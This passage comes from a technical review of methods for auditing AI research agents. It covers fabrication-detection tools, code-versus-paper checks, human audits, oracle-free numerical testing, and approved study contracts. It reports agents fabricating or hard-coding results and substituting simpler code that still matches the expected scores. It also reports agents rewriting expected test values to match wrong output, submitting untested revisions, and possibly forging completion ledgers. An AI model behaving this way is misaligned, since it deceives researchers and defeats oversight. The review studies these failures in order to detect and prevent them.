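1. **Extraction.** It lists each numerical result in the tables and results section, and each figure, as a separate claim. It leaves out settings such as the number of training rounds.
2. **Static analysis.** It reads the code, data and logs without running anything, and decides the claims that these settle.
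3. **Execution.** For each remaining claim, it runs the smallest command that could settle the matter. If a file is missing, it first tries to regenerate it with the paper's own code.
4. **Verdict.** It assigns each claim to one of six categories.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | Fault A |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure | Fault E |
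| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match, but the number doesn't | A paper gives a gain of about 10 percentage points, and its results file gives 2.2 |
| Verified | Code, logs or a new run support the claim | Fault C, if the report doesn't mention units |
| Insufficient evidence | Relevant code exists but doesn't settle the claim | The run would take too long |
| No code files | Nothing relevant exists | The script is missing |

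If a claim fits several kinds of fabrication, the first in the table applies. "Fabrication" has a wider meaning here than elsewhere in this report because it includes programming mistakes that make the code differ from the paper.

FabScore can give a "verified" verdict without running the code. It may accept logs and files that the original agent saved, and under its instructions, it must not repeat a run if existing outputs suffice. This saves a lot of computing time, but such a verdict is no stronger than a check on saved files.

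Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers. Three automated research systems (AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS) wrote 90 of them. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. Of the 6,978 claims, FabScore classified 50.0% as verified, 21.2% as fabricated and 28.8% as unverifiable.

| Source | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
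|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

FabScore classed 11.7% of all claims in the accepted conference papers as fabricated, but more than two-thirds of the claims in those papers were impossible to check. Among the claims it could settle, the fabricated share was about 37% in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones.

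The comparison between systems isn't controlled either. AI Scientist worked with fixed datasets and code templates, which leave less room for invention, and FARS is the newest of the three. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models and a more elaborate design explain FARS's low rate, but didn't test this.

Reading the code and logs seems to have exposed more fabrications than rerunning the code did. Of the 1,479 fabricated claims, 1,174 were experiment fabrications, most often because the code simulated or hard-coded a value instead of computing it. In 86% of the 206 result fabrications, the paper contradicted a stored log or file, and in only 10%, about 21 claims, it contradicted a new run. New runs may have contributed to other verdicts too.

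Reading a paper is a poor substitute for examining its code. The conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabrications that FabScore found in the submissions.

### What a precision of 98.6% leaves out

To test FabScore, Chen and colleagues asked six AI researchers to examine the claims it had flagged as fabricated in 30 of the papers. Two researchers judged each claim separately and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed that 142 of the 144 claims were fabricated, so the tool's *precision*, the share of flagged claims that really are fabrications, was 98.6%.

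Chen and colleagues checked only the claims that FabScore flagged, so their test did not measure *recall*, the share of all fabrications that the tool flags. The 142 correct flags would mean a recall of 95% if the 30 papers contained 150 fabrications, but 10% if they contained 1,420. The precision is 98.6% in both cases. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say that finding every fabrication by hand would take too much work.

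The researchers' comparison of two coding agents suggests that the tool missed many fabricated claims. The 98.6% precision was with Claude Code. With OpenAI's Codex, the tool flagged 337 claims in the same 30 papers, and the researchers confirmed 270 of them. Its precision was lower, at 80.1%, but the papers evidently contained at least 270 fabricated claims. Claude Code therefore found at most 53% of the fabricated claims. This bound is rough, because the two agents may have divided the papers into claims differently.

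They chose Claude Code for the full set of 144 papers to avoid false accusations of fabrication. That is a sensible choice, but it means the true rate may be well above 21.2%.

Hui Chen and Bryan Hooi co-wrote both FabScore and the paper that introduced MLR-Agent, so for that source they were auditing their own system. MLR-Agent had one of the two highest rates, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism.

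### Four checks on a finished paper

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, describe an audit that Google researchers designed around a principle they call Chain-of-Evidence: every claim must trace through recorded steps to a source. The audit needs only the finished paper, its code and its list of references. It makes four checks:

- **Score verification.** A language model extracts the main score from the paper. The audit runs the submitted code again with the benchmark's own evaluator and compares the two scores, with a tolerance that adapts to the evaluator's noise.
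- **Specification violation.** Language models look for code that breaks the rules of the task, for instance by writing in the answers to known test cases. The majority verdict of several readings counts.
- **Reference verification.** Software looks up each reference in several scholarly databases. A model then compares the details, in case the paper attaches a real identifier to an invented description.
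- **Method-code alignment.** A model reads the method section beside the code, again several times. A simplified description passes, but a fundamentally different algorithm fails.

The second and fourth checks cover cases that a rerun can't. If the answers are written into the code, every run returns the same excellent score. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) mentions papers that advertised "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" when the code was a simple fixed rule, and rerunning that rule would also reproduce its score.

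Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems, on problems such as scheduling database transactions. Only 42% of papers from the worst system passed score verification. Up to 21% of a system's references did not exist. The share of papers that described the method their code implemented ranged from 20% to 80% across the four competing systems.

The fifth system, Google's own ScientistOne, did best. All 12 of the papers that entered the score check passed, none of its 337 references was invented, and 14 of 15 method descriptions matched the code. The same team designed the audit and built ScientistOne to meet the audit's standard. ScientistOne retrieves its references from a scholarly database and checks its claims against logs before it releases a paper, so it should do well on these tests. The result shows that those precautions work, but it is weak evidence about errors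 outside the four checks. The sample is also small. A system that failed score verification 22% of the time would still pass 12 in a row about once in twenty attempts.

### Comparing the code with a reference method

If the agent is reproducing a known method, the audit can compare its code with that method directly and not just with the agent's description. ABE-Ralph starts from a file that lists the components the original paper requires, the minimum amount of data, and the measure of success. After the run it makes three checks, and the work must pass all of them:

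- The numbers must satisfy the two conditions given above, on the tolerance and on which method wins.
- A model compares the list of requirements with the code's behaviour and the logs, looking for changes to the procedure.
- Software parses the code without running it and maps which functions call which others. The map must resemble that of the reference method closely enough, and every required component must be present.

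*Beyond Execution* gives an example of why matching the expected scores isn't enough. An agent had to reproduce a system that retrieves documents and then generates an answer from them. The generator wouldn't compile, so the agent replaced it with a search for exactly matching text. The replacement matched the expected scores without any training. A rerun would have matched them too, even though the code lacked the required generator.

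For fault E, the map of the script would contain no line-fitting routine, so the third check would fail. The check would miss fault C, because the script has the right structure and only misinterprets its input. The check could also pass a component that is present in the code but never affects the result, and it might fail a correct component with an unusual structure.

Of the 30 attempts, 93% ran successfully, but only 13 (43.3%) passed all three checks. Some failures were harmless. In two attempts, the values were correct, but the agent had saved them under names the checking program didn't expect.

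Like ScientistOne, ABE-Ralph audited work by its own agent. An attempt counted as clean if it passed the system's own checks, and the paper reports no independent review to show how many bad attempts passed. With every check on, the work scored 44.2 on average. Switching off one check at a time lowered that score by 0.7 points for the numerical check, 1.6 for the comparison of code structure, and 5.5 for the model's reading. Because the score measures the general quality of the work, these drops don't show how many errors each check catches.

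### People with the code and the logs

People also audited FARS, one of the systems that FabScore audited. The company Analemma ran it in public for 417 hours, and in that time it wrote 166 papers on AI research at about $1,120 each. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report volunteer reviewers' assessments of 140 of these papers in *FARS*.

The reviewers had each paper's code, experiment logs and raw outputs, and had to check the paper against these files for eight kinds of problem:

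- invented references
- made-up or untraceable results
- false claims of novelty
- methods that don't exist or don't match the code
- mathematical errors
- internal contradictions
- biased experimental designs
- empty or overconfident language

The audit relies on saved files and can be done without repeating any experiments. Unlike FabScore, it covers the study's design and references as well as the numbers.

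Reviewers recorded an integrity violation in 47 of 282 reviews, affecting 39 papers (27.9%). FabScore had found fabrication in 10% of the 30 FARS papers it examined. Some of the difference is because the human audit had a wider scope, and some could be due to chance, since FabScore's sample was small.

The written comments were harsher than the formal verdicts. A language model classified the comments and found that 44% of reviews mentioned at least one of the eight problems. Reviewers treated some problems much more seriously than others. They recorded a violation in 20 of the 22 reviews that mentioned an invented or misdescribed method, but in only 22 of the 64 that mentioned a biased design.

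Reviewers reported violations in 43.5% of reviews that rated the paper 0 out of 10, and in 2.0% of those that rated it 6, the highest rating given. Tang and colleagues conclude that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. Reviewers may also have given low ratings because they had found violations. If so, a high rating from someone who hasn't checked the files would be no reassurance.

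This was another audit organised by the developers. Two of FARS's authors, Xiangkun Hu and Xiangyang Liu, are also listed as reviewers. Almost a third of the 140 papers had only one reviewer, so a second reader might have found more. But the company published nearly all of the reviews along with the papers and their files, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

### What most developers don't release

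An outsider can repeat these checks only with the right material. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 20 (83%) had released code, but only 9 (38%) had released seeds or execution traces, the step-by-step records of a run. Ding and colleagues judged this from public material and didn't test whether the released code still works, so the share of systems an outsider could rerun may be lower than 83%.

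At least eleven of the systems therefore released code with neither seeds nor traces. An outsider can run that code but can't repeat the run that produced a published number. They have to use new seeds and pay for enough runs to estimate a tolerance. If the published number falls outside that tolerance, it may have come from a lucky seed or an unrecorded setting, or it may not have come from any run. A trace would usually show which of these happened.

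A third of the systems also didn't disclose how their developers or agents chose which result to report, so a reader can't tell whether a score was typical or the best of many attempts. Asking the agent to repeat the study doesn't help much, because it may choose a different method, as the agents planning the bacterial study for Galaxy did.

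## Testing a computation whose right answer is unknown

Rerunning the computation cannot show that the 0.36 in fault C is wrong. To detect the error, a tester needs an *oracle*, a means of determining whether an output is correct. A benchmark's answer key is an oracle, but new research has no answer key because nobody knows the answer yet.

*On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) discusses programs that have no oracle (a way to tell whether the output is right), or whose right output would take too much work to establish. A tester can still check a weaker condition, such as whether the output obeys a physical law. A program that fails a valid check of this kind is wrong, but one that passes may still contain an error the check doesn't cover.

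### Special cases with a known answer

The tester can run the same code on a simpler problem with a known answer. For example, a program that simulates many planets should produce an elliptical orbit when given only one planet and a star.

If no solved problem is close enough, the tester can construct one. Patrick Roache (2002) explains how in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*. Suppose a program solves the equation *u*″ = *f* for a function *u* that is zero at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The tester chooses a solution, such as *u* = sin(π*x*), which doesn't need to describe anything real. Differentiating it twice gives *f* = −π² sin(π*x*). Given this *f*, the program should return sin(π*x*), apart from a small numerical error.

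A special case can be too simple to reveal a fault. Suppose a tester gives the station script an invented record that rises in a straight line by 0.20 °C per decade. With fault E, the script uses only the first and last years, yet it still gets 0.20 for this record. Fault C also goes undetected, because the tester wrote the record in Celsius and the script mishandles only Fahrenheit files. Adding some variation between years would expose fault E. To expose fault C, the test record has to come from the same archive, in the same format as the other files.

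### Properties that any right answer must have

Many simulations must conserve some quantity. For example, an epidemic model that moves people between "healthy", "infected" and "recovered" must keep the total number of people the same. Checking this takes one sum per time step. However, a model with twice the correct infection rate would also pass this check.

Physical limits can also expose errors when the right answer is unknown. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) gives an example from X-ray tomography, which reconstructs the inside of an object from images taken at many angles. The generated code assumed that the angles covered 360 degrees when they covered only 180. The reconstruction had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values, which are physically impossible.

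If the result is supposed to solve an equation, the tester can put it back into that equation. The *residual* is the amount by which the two sides differ. A small residual doesn't always mean a small error, as these two equations show:

*x* + *y* = 2
*x* + 1.0001*y* = 2.0001

The solution is *x* = 1, *y* = 1. But *x* = 2, *y* = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001, although both values are off by 1. A problem's *condition number* measures how much the problem can magnify small errors. Here it is about 40,000, so the tester would need a much stricter limit on the residual.

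### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

A few calculations are much easier to check than to perform. Rūsiņš Freivalds (1977) gave an example in *Probabilistic Machines Can Use Less Running Time*. Suppose an agent multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and reports *C* as the product. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications of single numbers.

The harness can instead choose a vector *r* of random zeros and ones, calculate *Br* and then *A*(*Br*), and compare the result with *Cr*. If *C* is right, the two are equal for every *r*. The check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, which for *n* = 10,000 is 300 million instead of a trillion.

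For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product *AB* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent reports 51 instead of 50.

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | **Fails** |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | **Fails** |

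If *C* is not the product *AB*, at least half of the possible vectors *r* of 0s and 1s expose the error. To see why, let *D* = *AB* − *C*. Since *C* is wrong, some row of *D* has a nonzero entry, say in column *j*. The test misses the error only if *Dr* = 0, which requires that row's product with *r* to be zero. If every other entry of *r* is held fixed, changing the *j*-th from 0 to 1 changes this product, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. A wrong *C* therefore passes one trial with a probability of at most 1/2, and *k* independent trials with a probability of at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, which is less than one in a million for twenty trials.

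The harness must choose *r* after the agent has submitted *C*, because an agent that knew *r* could construct a wrong matrix that passes. Computers round decimal numbers, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and an error smaller than that tolerance can pass. The test also can't show whether *A* and *B* were the right matrices to multiply.

### Refining the grid

Programs that simulate heat, air or stress usually divide space into a grid and calculate approximate values at its points. A finer grid should give a smaller error, and for many methods, theory predicts how quickly the error should fall. If *e*(*h*) is the error with grid spacing *h*, the *observed order* is

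*p* = log₂(*e*(*h*) / *e*(*h*/2)).

Suppose halving the grid spacing cuts the error from 0.040 to 0.010. The ratio is 4, so the observed order of accuracy is log₂(4) = 2. If theory predicts an order of 2 and the tester observes 1, the code may have a bug, or the grid may still be too coarse for the prediction to apply.

Calculating the error requires the right answer, but the tester can estimate the order without it by using three grids. If the three grids give 1.0400, 1.0100 and 1.0025, the differences are 0.0300 and 0.0075, and their ratio is again 4. For a method of order 2, the remaining error is about a third of the last difference, so the results are approaching 1.0000. Lewis Fry Richardson published this kind of extrapolation in 1911.

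Code can converge to the solution of the wrong equation. Suppose the three numbers are temperatures in a metal rod that loses heat through its sides, and the agent left out the term for this loss. The correct answer is 0.80, but the program still converges to 1.0000 with an order of 2, and a finer grid brings it closer to that wrong answer. Testing the program with a manufactured solution would expose the omission if the tester derived the test from the full equation. If the tester also forgot the heat loss, the program would pass this test as well as the convergence test.

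### Comparing related runs

Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still test a program that calculates it, because sin(π − *x*) must equal sin(*x*). T. Y. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced this approach in *Metamorphic Testing*. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs have the expected relationship.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, describe a case where this worked. They studied agents that write *finite element* code, which divides an object into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for a rubber-like material. Its results matched a known exact solution for uniform deformation to within about 10⁻¹¹, but the program still contained errors.

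A separate agent, GPT-6 Astra, tested the program with other loads and grids, which exposed an error in one part of the calculation. After Fable corrected the error, Astra shifted every point on the object's boundary by the same distance. Every point inside should then have moved by that distance, but one didn't. Fable traced the problem to a wrong derivative, and the corrected program passed all 27 of Astra's checks and the benchmark's own evaluation.

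### A second program

Reimplementation, in which someone else writes new code from a description of the method, catches an error only if the new code doesn't contain the same error.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) reports a test of how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

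Two programs written by the same language model, or by models with similar training, may share even more errors. Their agreement is also weak evidence if the specification is wrong, because both may follow it correctly.

### Which tests expose the station faults

The harness can apply several of these tests to the station script. To test fault B, it runs the script with the same four files missing as in the original run. Suppose also that the stations have annual mean temperatures of about 10 °C, or 50 °F.

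| Test | Fault B: four stations dropped | Fault C: Fahrenheit read as Celsius | Fault E: first and last years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every temperature: the mean trend should double | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Raise the second-last year in each record: the mean trend should rise | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |
| Add a trend of 0.24 per decade to the numbers in one file: the mean should rise by 0.01 | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
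| No annual mean should exceed 40 °C | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |
| A station from the same archive should have its published trend | Passes | **Fails** | Usually **fails** |

In the third test, fault B gives a rise of 0.012, because the script divides by 20 instead of 24.

Fault C passes the doubling test because doubling the input also doubles the wrong trend, from 0.36 to 0.72.

A range for annual temperatures works well here because no place on Earth has an annual mean of 50 °C. The same check would miss cold stations, since 14 °F (−10 °C) would pass as 14 °C. A plausible range for the trend is less reliable, because 0.36 lies outside a range of 0.1 to 0.3 but inside a range of 0 to 0.5, and a narrow range might block a real discovery. As with a tolerance, someone has to choose the range before seeing the result.

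### An automatic judge for simulation code

Choosing suitable tests usually requires an expert. Yang tried to automate some of that work with a three-part pipeline. A planning agent turns a scientist's description into a specification with six sections: the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting conditions, the quantities to report and the required accuracy. A *Judge* checks this specification, and an execution agent then writes and runs the code.

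Before the run, the Judge applies five gates:

1. The units in the equations must be consistent.
2. The boundary and starting conditions must be complete and compatible.
3. The problem must have a unique solution that changes only slightly when the data change slightly, and the numerical method must converge to it.
4. The specification must describe a well-defined type of problem.
5. The computer must be able to handle the resolution that the required accuracy demands.

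If the specification fails, the planning agent can redesign it up to three times, or the Judge rejects the problem and reports which condition it violates. After the run, the Judge checks for conservation, symmetry, physical limits and small residuals. Yang describes the Judge's checks as deterministic, so they don't depend on a language model's assessment.

The pipeline also calculates a limit on the total error,

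*ε*<sub>total</sub> ≤ Σ *L*<sub>*k*</sub> *ε*<sub>*k*</sub>,

where *ε*<sub>*k*</sub> is the error from step *k* and *L*<sub>*k*</sub> is the most that later steps can magnify it. For example, an error of 0.001 that later steps magnify at most five times adds no more than 0.005.

Yang ran 134 cases: 12 problems used to design the Judge, 72 submitted by outside scientists, and 50 built to make the pipeline fail. Without the Judge, 56 cases (42%) gave a wrong answer with no warning. The gates reduced this to 8 (6%), and the audit after the run reduced it to 2 (1.5%).

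The 72 outside tasks are the best evidence, because nobody had used them to design the checks. Twelve scientists from different institutions each submitted six problems they had already solved. Yang fixed the criteria for success before the first run, and a coordinator from outside the company collected all the tasks.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Correct with the Judge | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
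| Textbook | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Standard | 30 | 27 | 17 |
| Research level | 24 | 19 | 7 |
| All | 72 | 64 (89%) | 38 (53%) |

The audit flagged quality problems in 6 of the 64 correct results, and the parties resolved 5 of them after consultation. Of the other eight tasks, the Judge rejected five, two ran out of memory and one gave a wrong answer. Three of the five rejections were right because the problems had no well-defined solution, and the other two were due to ambiguous descriptions. Removing the third gate had the largest effect, reducing the number of correct results from 64 to 50.

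### Where the Judge fails

The two remaining failures occurred near *bifurcations*, where a small change in the conditions leads to a different kind of solution. For example, a straight rod under increasing pressure suddenly buckles to one side. A program may still return a straight rod, which satisfies the equations but isn't how a real rod would behave. Near a bifurcation, the possible magnification *L* grows without limit, so the error bound becomes useless.

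Yang proposes changing a parameter by 5% and flagging the result if the solution changes by more than half. Like the checks above, this compares related runs, but Yang hasn't yet implemented it.

The count of two failures is uncertain. Yang's list of constructed cases shows three that the final audit missed, which would make the rate 2.2%. The paper also says in one place that the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in another that they ran on the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is unclear which model produced the results.

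The specification is a greater weakness, because a language model writes it. Given 20 ambiguous or incomplete descriptions, the planning agent wrote the wrong equations for four. Yang reports in one passage that the Judge caught all four and in another that it caught 75%. If a wrong but consistent specification passes, the Judge can certify a solution that satisfies the specification but doesn't solve the intended problem.

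Yang is the paper's only author and the sole founder of the company that develops the pipeline. The outside coordinator and scientists reduce this conflict of interest for the 72 tasks. Three independent researchers repeated the tests on the 12 development problems, but not on the 72 tasks, where a replication would be more informative.

### When agents write the tests

Hamdi and colleagues measured how well language models test numerical code. They had 15 models write solutions and tests for 17 finite element tasks. A solution had to match the outputs of a reference program. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the reference program and rejected versions with deliberate errors.

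| Model | Correct solutions | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

The model that was best at programming was therefore mediocre at testing. The models did not run any code, so these scores may not show how well they test their own programs during a longer session.

In another experiment, six models could run their code and revise it before submitting. Claude Opus 5, in a simple harness, had a 96.5% chance of producing at least one correct solution in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of getting all three right. Several attempts therefore help only if a check can identify a correct solution.

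Hamdi and colleagues then examined all 249 complete but wrong submissions from this experiment. They sorted the faults in the agents' own checks into six kinds, and a submission could have more than one kind.

| Fault in the agent's checks | Share of submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of test case | 73.1% | The agent tested only a perfect cube, and the program failed on distorted shapes |
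| Only general properties | 70.3% | The agent took a symmetrical matrix as proof that the formulas were right |
| The same error in the code and the test | 28.5% | The agent misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both |
| Changing the test to fit the result | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Editing the code after the last test | 6.0% | The agent submitted a revision that it had never run |
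| Tests that hardly anything could fail | 4.4% | The tolerance was larger than the expected movement, so an output of zero would pass |

Three language models sorted the submissions and gave identical labels for only 104 of them. A fourth model decided the other 145, so the percentages are approximate.

The untested revisions are the easiest fault for a harness to prevent. The simple harness accepted a submission only if the latest run had ended without an error message, but it didn't check whether the submitted code was the code in that run. Of the 15 untested revisions, 14 occurred in the simple harness. A harness can prevent them by computing a digest of the tested file and accepting only a file with the same digest.

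### An external tester

The other faults need better tests, so Hamdi and colleagues also tried having a second agent do the testing. The tester reads the task and receives the compiled program, without its source code or the coder's conversation. It writes its own tests, keeps them for later versions, and sends back the names of the failed tests and an explanation. Only the tester can submit the program.

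When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, 79 of 85 submissions were correct (92.9%). When the models swapped roles, 75 of 85 were correct (88.2%). The two testers therefore approved 16 wrong programs out of 170 across both setups.

Fifteen of these 16 failures were in two tasks that required the agent to write the formulas for the same unusual triangular element. When the 15 models attempted these formulas as a separate task, only 4 of their 75 attempts succeeded. The tester may not have known the right values any better than the coder did. Knight and Leveson found the same problem with programs written by people.

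It is also unclear how much the separate tester helped. Astra scored 82.4% alone and 92.9% with Fable as its tester, but Fable scored 87.1% alone and 88.2% with Astra as its tester. The models working alone couldn't run code, so some of the gain may come from running and revising the programs rather than from the second agent. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same tools and computing budget as the pair.

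### Generating a checker for each task

A tester that sees the program can adapt its tests as the work progresses. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system in which a language model writes a *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects attempts at a task, before any attempt exists. The system receives the task description and the starting files, but no reference solution or official tests.

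Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

- **A list of evidence** states what the verifier will be able to see, such as the final files. Where the files and the agent's account of its work conflict, the files decide. If no available evidence can confirm a requirement, the verifier has to leave it unchecked.
- **A library of rules** contains 19,603 requirements that a task may leave unstated. They cover finance, law, banking and airlines, but not science.
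- **Nine writing principles** include checking results rather than the method used, and making each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong.

The software then tests the new verifier. If the verifier crashes or accepts an attempt that is certainly wrong, such as the unchanged starting files, the model gets one chance to rewrite it.

In one scientific task, a program had to locate damage in a plate. The verifier produced by an ordinary coding agent checked only that the program accepted and returned data in the right form, so it passed a dummy program that always answered "the centre". The verifier produced by Veritas constructed special cases with known answers by placing damage at chosen points, and it rejected the dummy.

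Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of each benchmark's official tests. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If two verifiers each pass half of the attempts, they should agree on 50% by chance. If they agree on 80%, *κ* is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A missing verdict counted as an error.

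| Benchmark | Tasks | Ordinary coding agent | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 58 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 138 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Research workflows (TB-Science 0.1) | 39 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The results in both columns come from the same language model, GLM-5.2, and most configurations ran only once. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the verifiers, OpenAI's own coding harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks with enough data to compare.

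Most of the verifiers' errors were false rejections. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so a laboratory that required a verifier's approval would block a lot of good work. More checks can make this worse. The customer-service verifiers written without the writing principles contained more checks but rejected more correct attempts, and *κ* fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

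Official tests more often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong work. Zhang and colleagues altered the reference solutions to the Terminal-Bench tasks, for example by cutting a script short, multiplying a number in an output file by 1.1 or emptying the file. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered versions. Some of the changes may have been harmless, so the fraction accepted isn't an error rate, but a person can examine each accepted version for a gap in the tests.

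## Comparing a study with the plan approved beforehand

A script can pass every test in the previous section even if the study is invalid. Suppose the station script is correct and all 24 records are genuine, but the agent tries several starting years and reports the one with the steepest trend. The trend is correct for that period, so an auditor can't see the problem without knowing which period the researchers agreed on or how many the agent tried.

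Waks and Glocker therefore propose a *study contract*, a machine-readable plan that a person approves before the run. Software then compares the plan with what the agent did.

### How correct code produces an invalid study

Leaving failed runs out of the count can bias a result. Suppose an agent trains a model in 24 jobs and four crash. The other 20 score 0.80 on average, and the four would have scored 0.50. The agent reports 0.80, but the average over all 24 would have been 0.75. Retrying a crashed job is harmless if the record keeps both attempts.

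The agent can also change the metric, for example by reporting the median of the 24 slopes when the plan specified the mean. It can apply the right metric to the wrong data, such as by testing a medical classifier on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data when the plan specified a new hospital. Unit tests don't catch this, because the code calculates the metric correctly on the wrong patients. The agent can omit a comparison or make it unfair, for example by giving the new method ten times as much training as the baseline. It can also claim more than the data support, such as a global trend based on 24 stations in one country.

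An agent can depart from the approved plan without intending to deceive anyone. Waks and Glocker note that scientific changes are often made in the same configuration files as routine engineering changes. For example, an agent might reduce the batch size, the number of examples a model processes at once, because the computer is short of memory, but this can also change what the model learns. A checker can't tell from the setting's name whether the edit matters, so the contract has to state whether the agent may change that setting.

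Researchers had this problem long before they used AI agents. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which seventy teams analysed the same brain-imaging data. No two teams used the same workflow, and their conclusions differed substantially.

### The eight parts of a contract

| Part | Weather-station version |
|---|---|
| Question and scope of the claim | The mean warming trend of these 24 stations, and no others |
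| Identity of the data | 24 named records from one archive, 1970 to 2020 |
| Arms, the methods or groups that the study compares | One method, a straight line fitted to each record |
| Metrics and decision rules | The unweighted mean of the slopes, in °C per decade |
| Expected-run manifest | 24 downloads and 24 fits |
| Evidence obligations, the evidence each claim needs | A download record and a slope for every station |
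| Authority and approval | The climatologist who approved the plan |
| Adaptation policy, the changes the agent may make | Three attempts per download; fewer stations need a new approval |

The *expected-run manifest* is a list of the planned runs, written before any of them starts. If the plan has 24 jobs and 20 succeed, the ledger of completed work still has to account for all 24, and a retry counts as another attempt at the same job. The plan should also state how to calculate the result when some jobs are missing, because accounting for all 24 doesn't mean dividing every average by 24.

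The evidence obligations limit what the report may claim. For example, a study without data from a second hospital could still report its benchmark result, but it could not make a claim about hospitals in general. Software can check some obligations, while others need a person's judgement. The plan also states whether anyone may waive an obligation, and a waiver can narrow the permitted claim.

When a person approves the plan, the system stores a digest of it, along with the identity of the software that translates it into settings for each run. Changing the plan or the software later cancels the approval. But the plan and the settings are different files, and comparing their digests can't show whether the settings follow the plan. For example, if the plan specifies annual temperatures and the software selects only July, every file could still match its stored digest.

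### The trust boundary

Waks and Glocker keep the approved plan, the record of who approved it and the checker's own rules where the agent can't change them. The agent may read the plan, draft a new one and propose changes, but only an authenticated person can approve a new plan or a change. That person must use a separate channel, so a "yes" typed into the chat doesn't count.

They also assume that the harness collects its observations in a way the agent can't tamper with. If that assumption fails, the contract compares the approved plan with a false account of the run. Protecting the log afterwards doesn't correct false entries, as explained in the section on pipelines.

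Their prototype covers only part of the design. In an audit of 14 unauthorised actions, it refused 11, and the audit never reached the other three. The step meant to block unsupported claims exists as a prototype with tests, but it isn't yet part of the usual process for producing a report.

In the weather station study, checking the ledger against the manifest exposes faults A and B if the harness writes the ledger. The check shows 20 completed downloads and four failures, and the approved plan doesn't allow a study of only 20 stations. If the agent's script writes the ledger, it can mark the four random series in fault A as complete, and the count comes to 24 out of 24. The manifest must also come from the approved plan, unlike the list that Claude Fable 5's completion checker took from its own launch script.

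This contract does not catch fault C, because all 24 downloads and fits are present and the report uses the planned unit. To catch it, the contract must also cover the units of the source files. If it specifies Celsius, the harness can read the unit in each file's header and stop when it finds Fahrenheit. If the headers give no unit, the contract could require the script to reproduce a published trend for one station from the same archive. Neither check would be in the contract if the person who approved the plan had not thought about units.

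### Identical packages, different plans

The central argument of Waks and Glocker is that some faults are out of reach for any checker that sees only the finished work. Call everything the checker sees the *package*. The argument has three premises:

1. Two studies can leave identical packages, both without some item *X*.
2. The first study's plan required *X* for its claim and the second study's plan made it optional. Both studies met every other requirement, so only the second is eligible to make the claim.
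3. A checker that sees only the package receives the same input both times. It must therefore give the same verdict, or, if it makes random choices, the same chance of each verdict.

It follows that the checker can't reliably tell the eligible study from the ineligible one.

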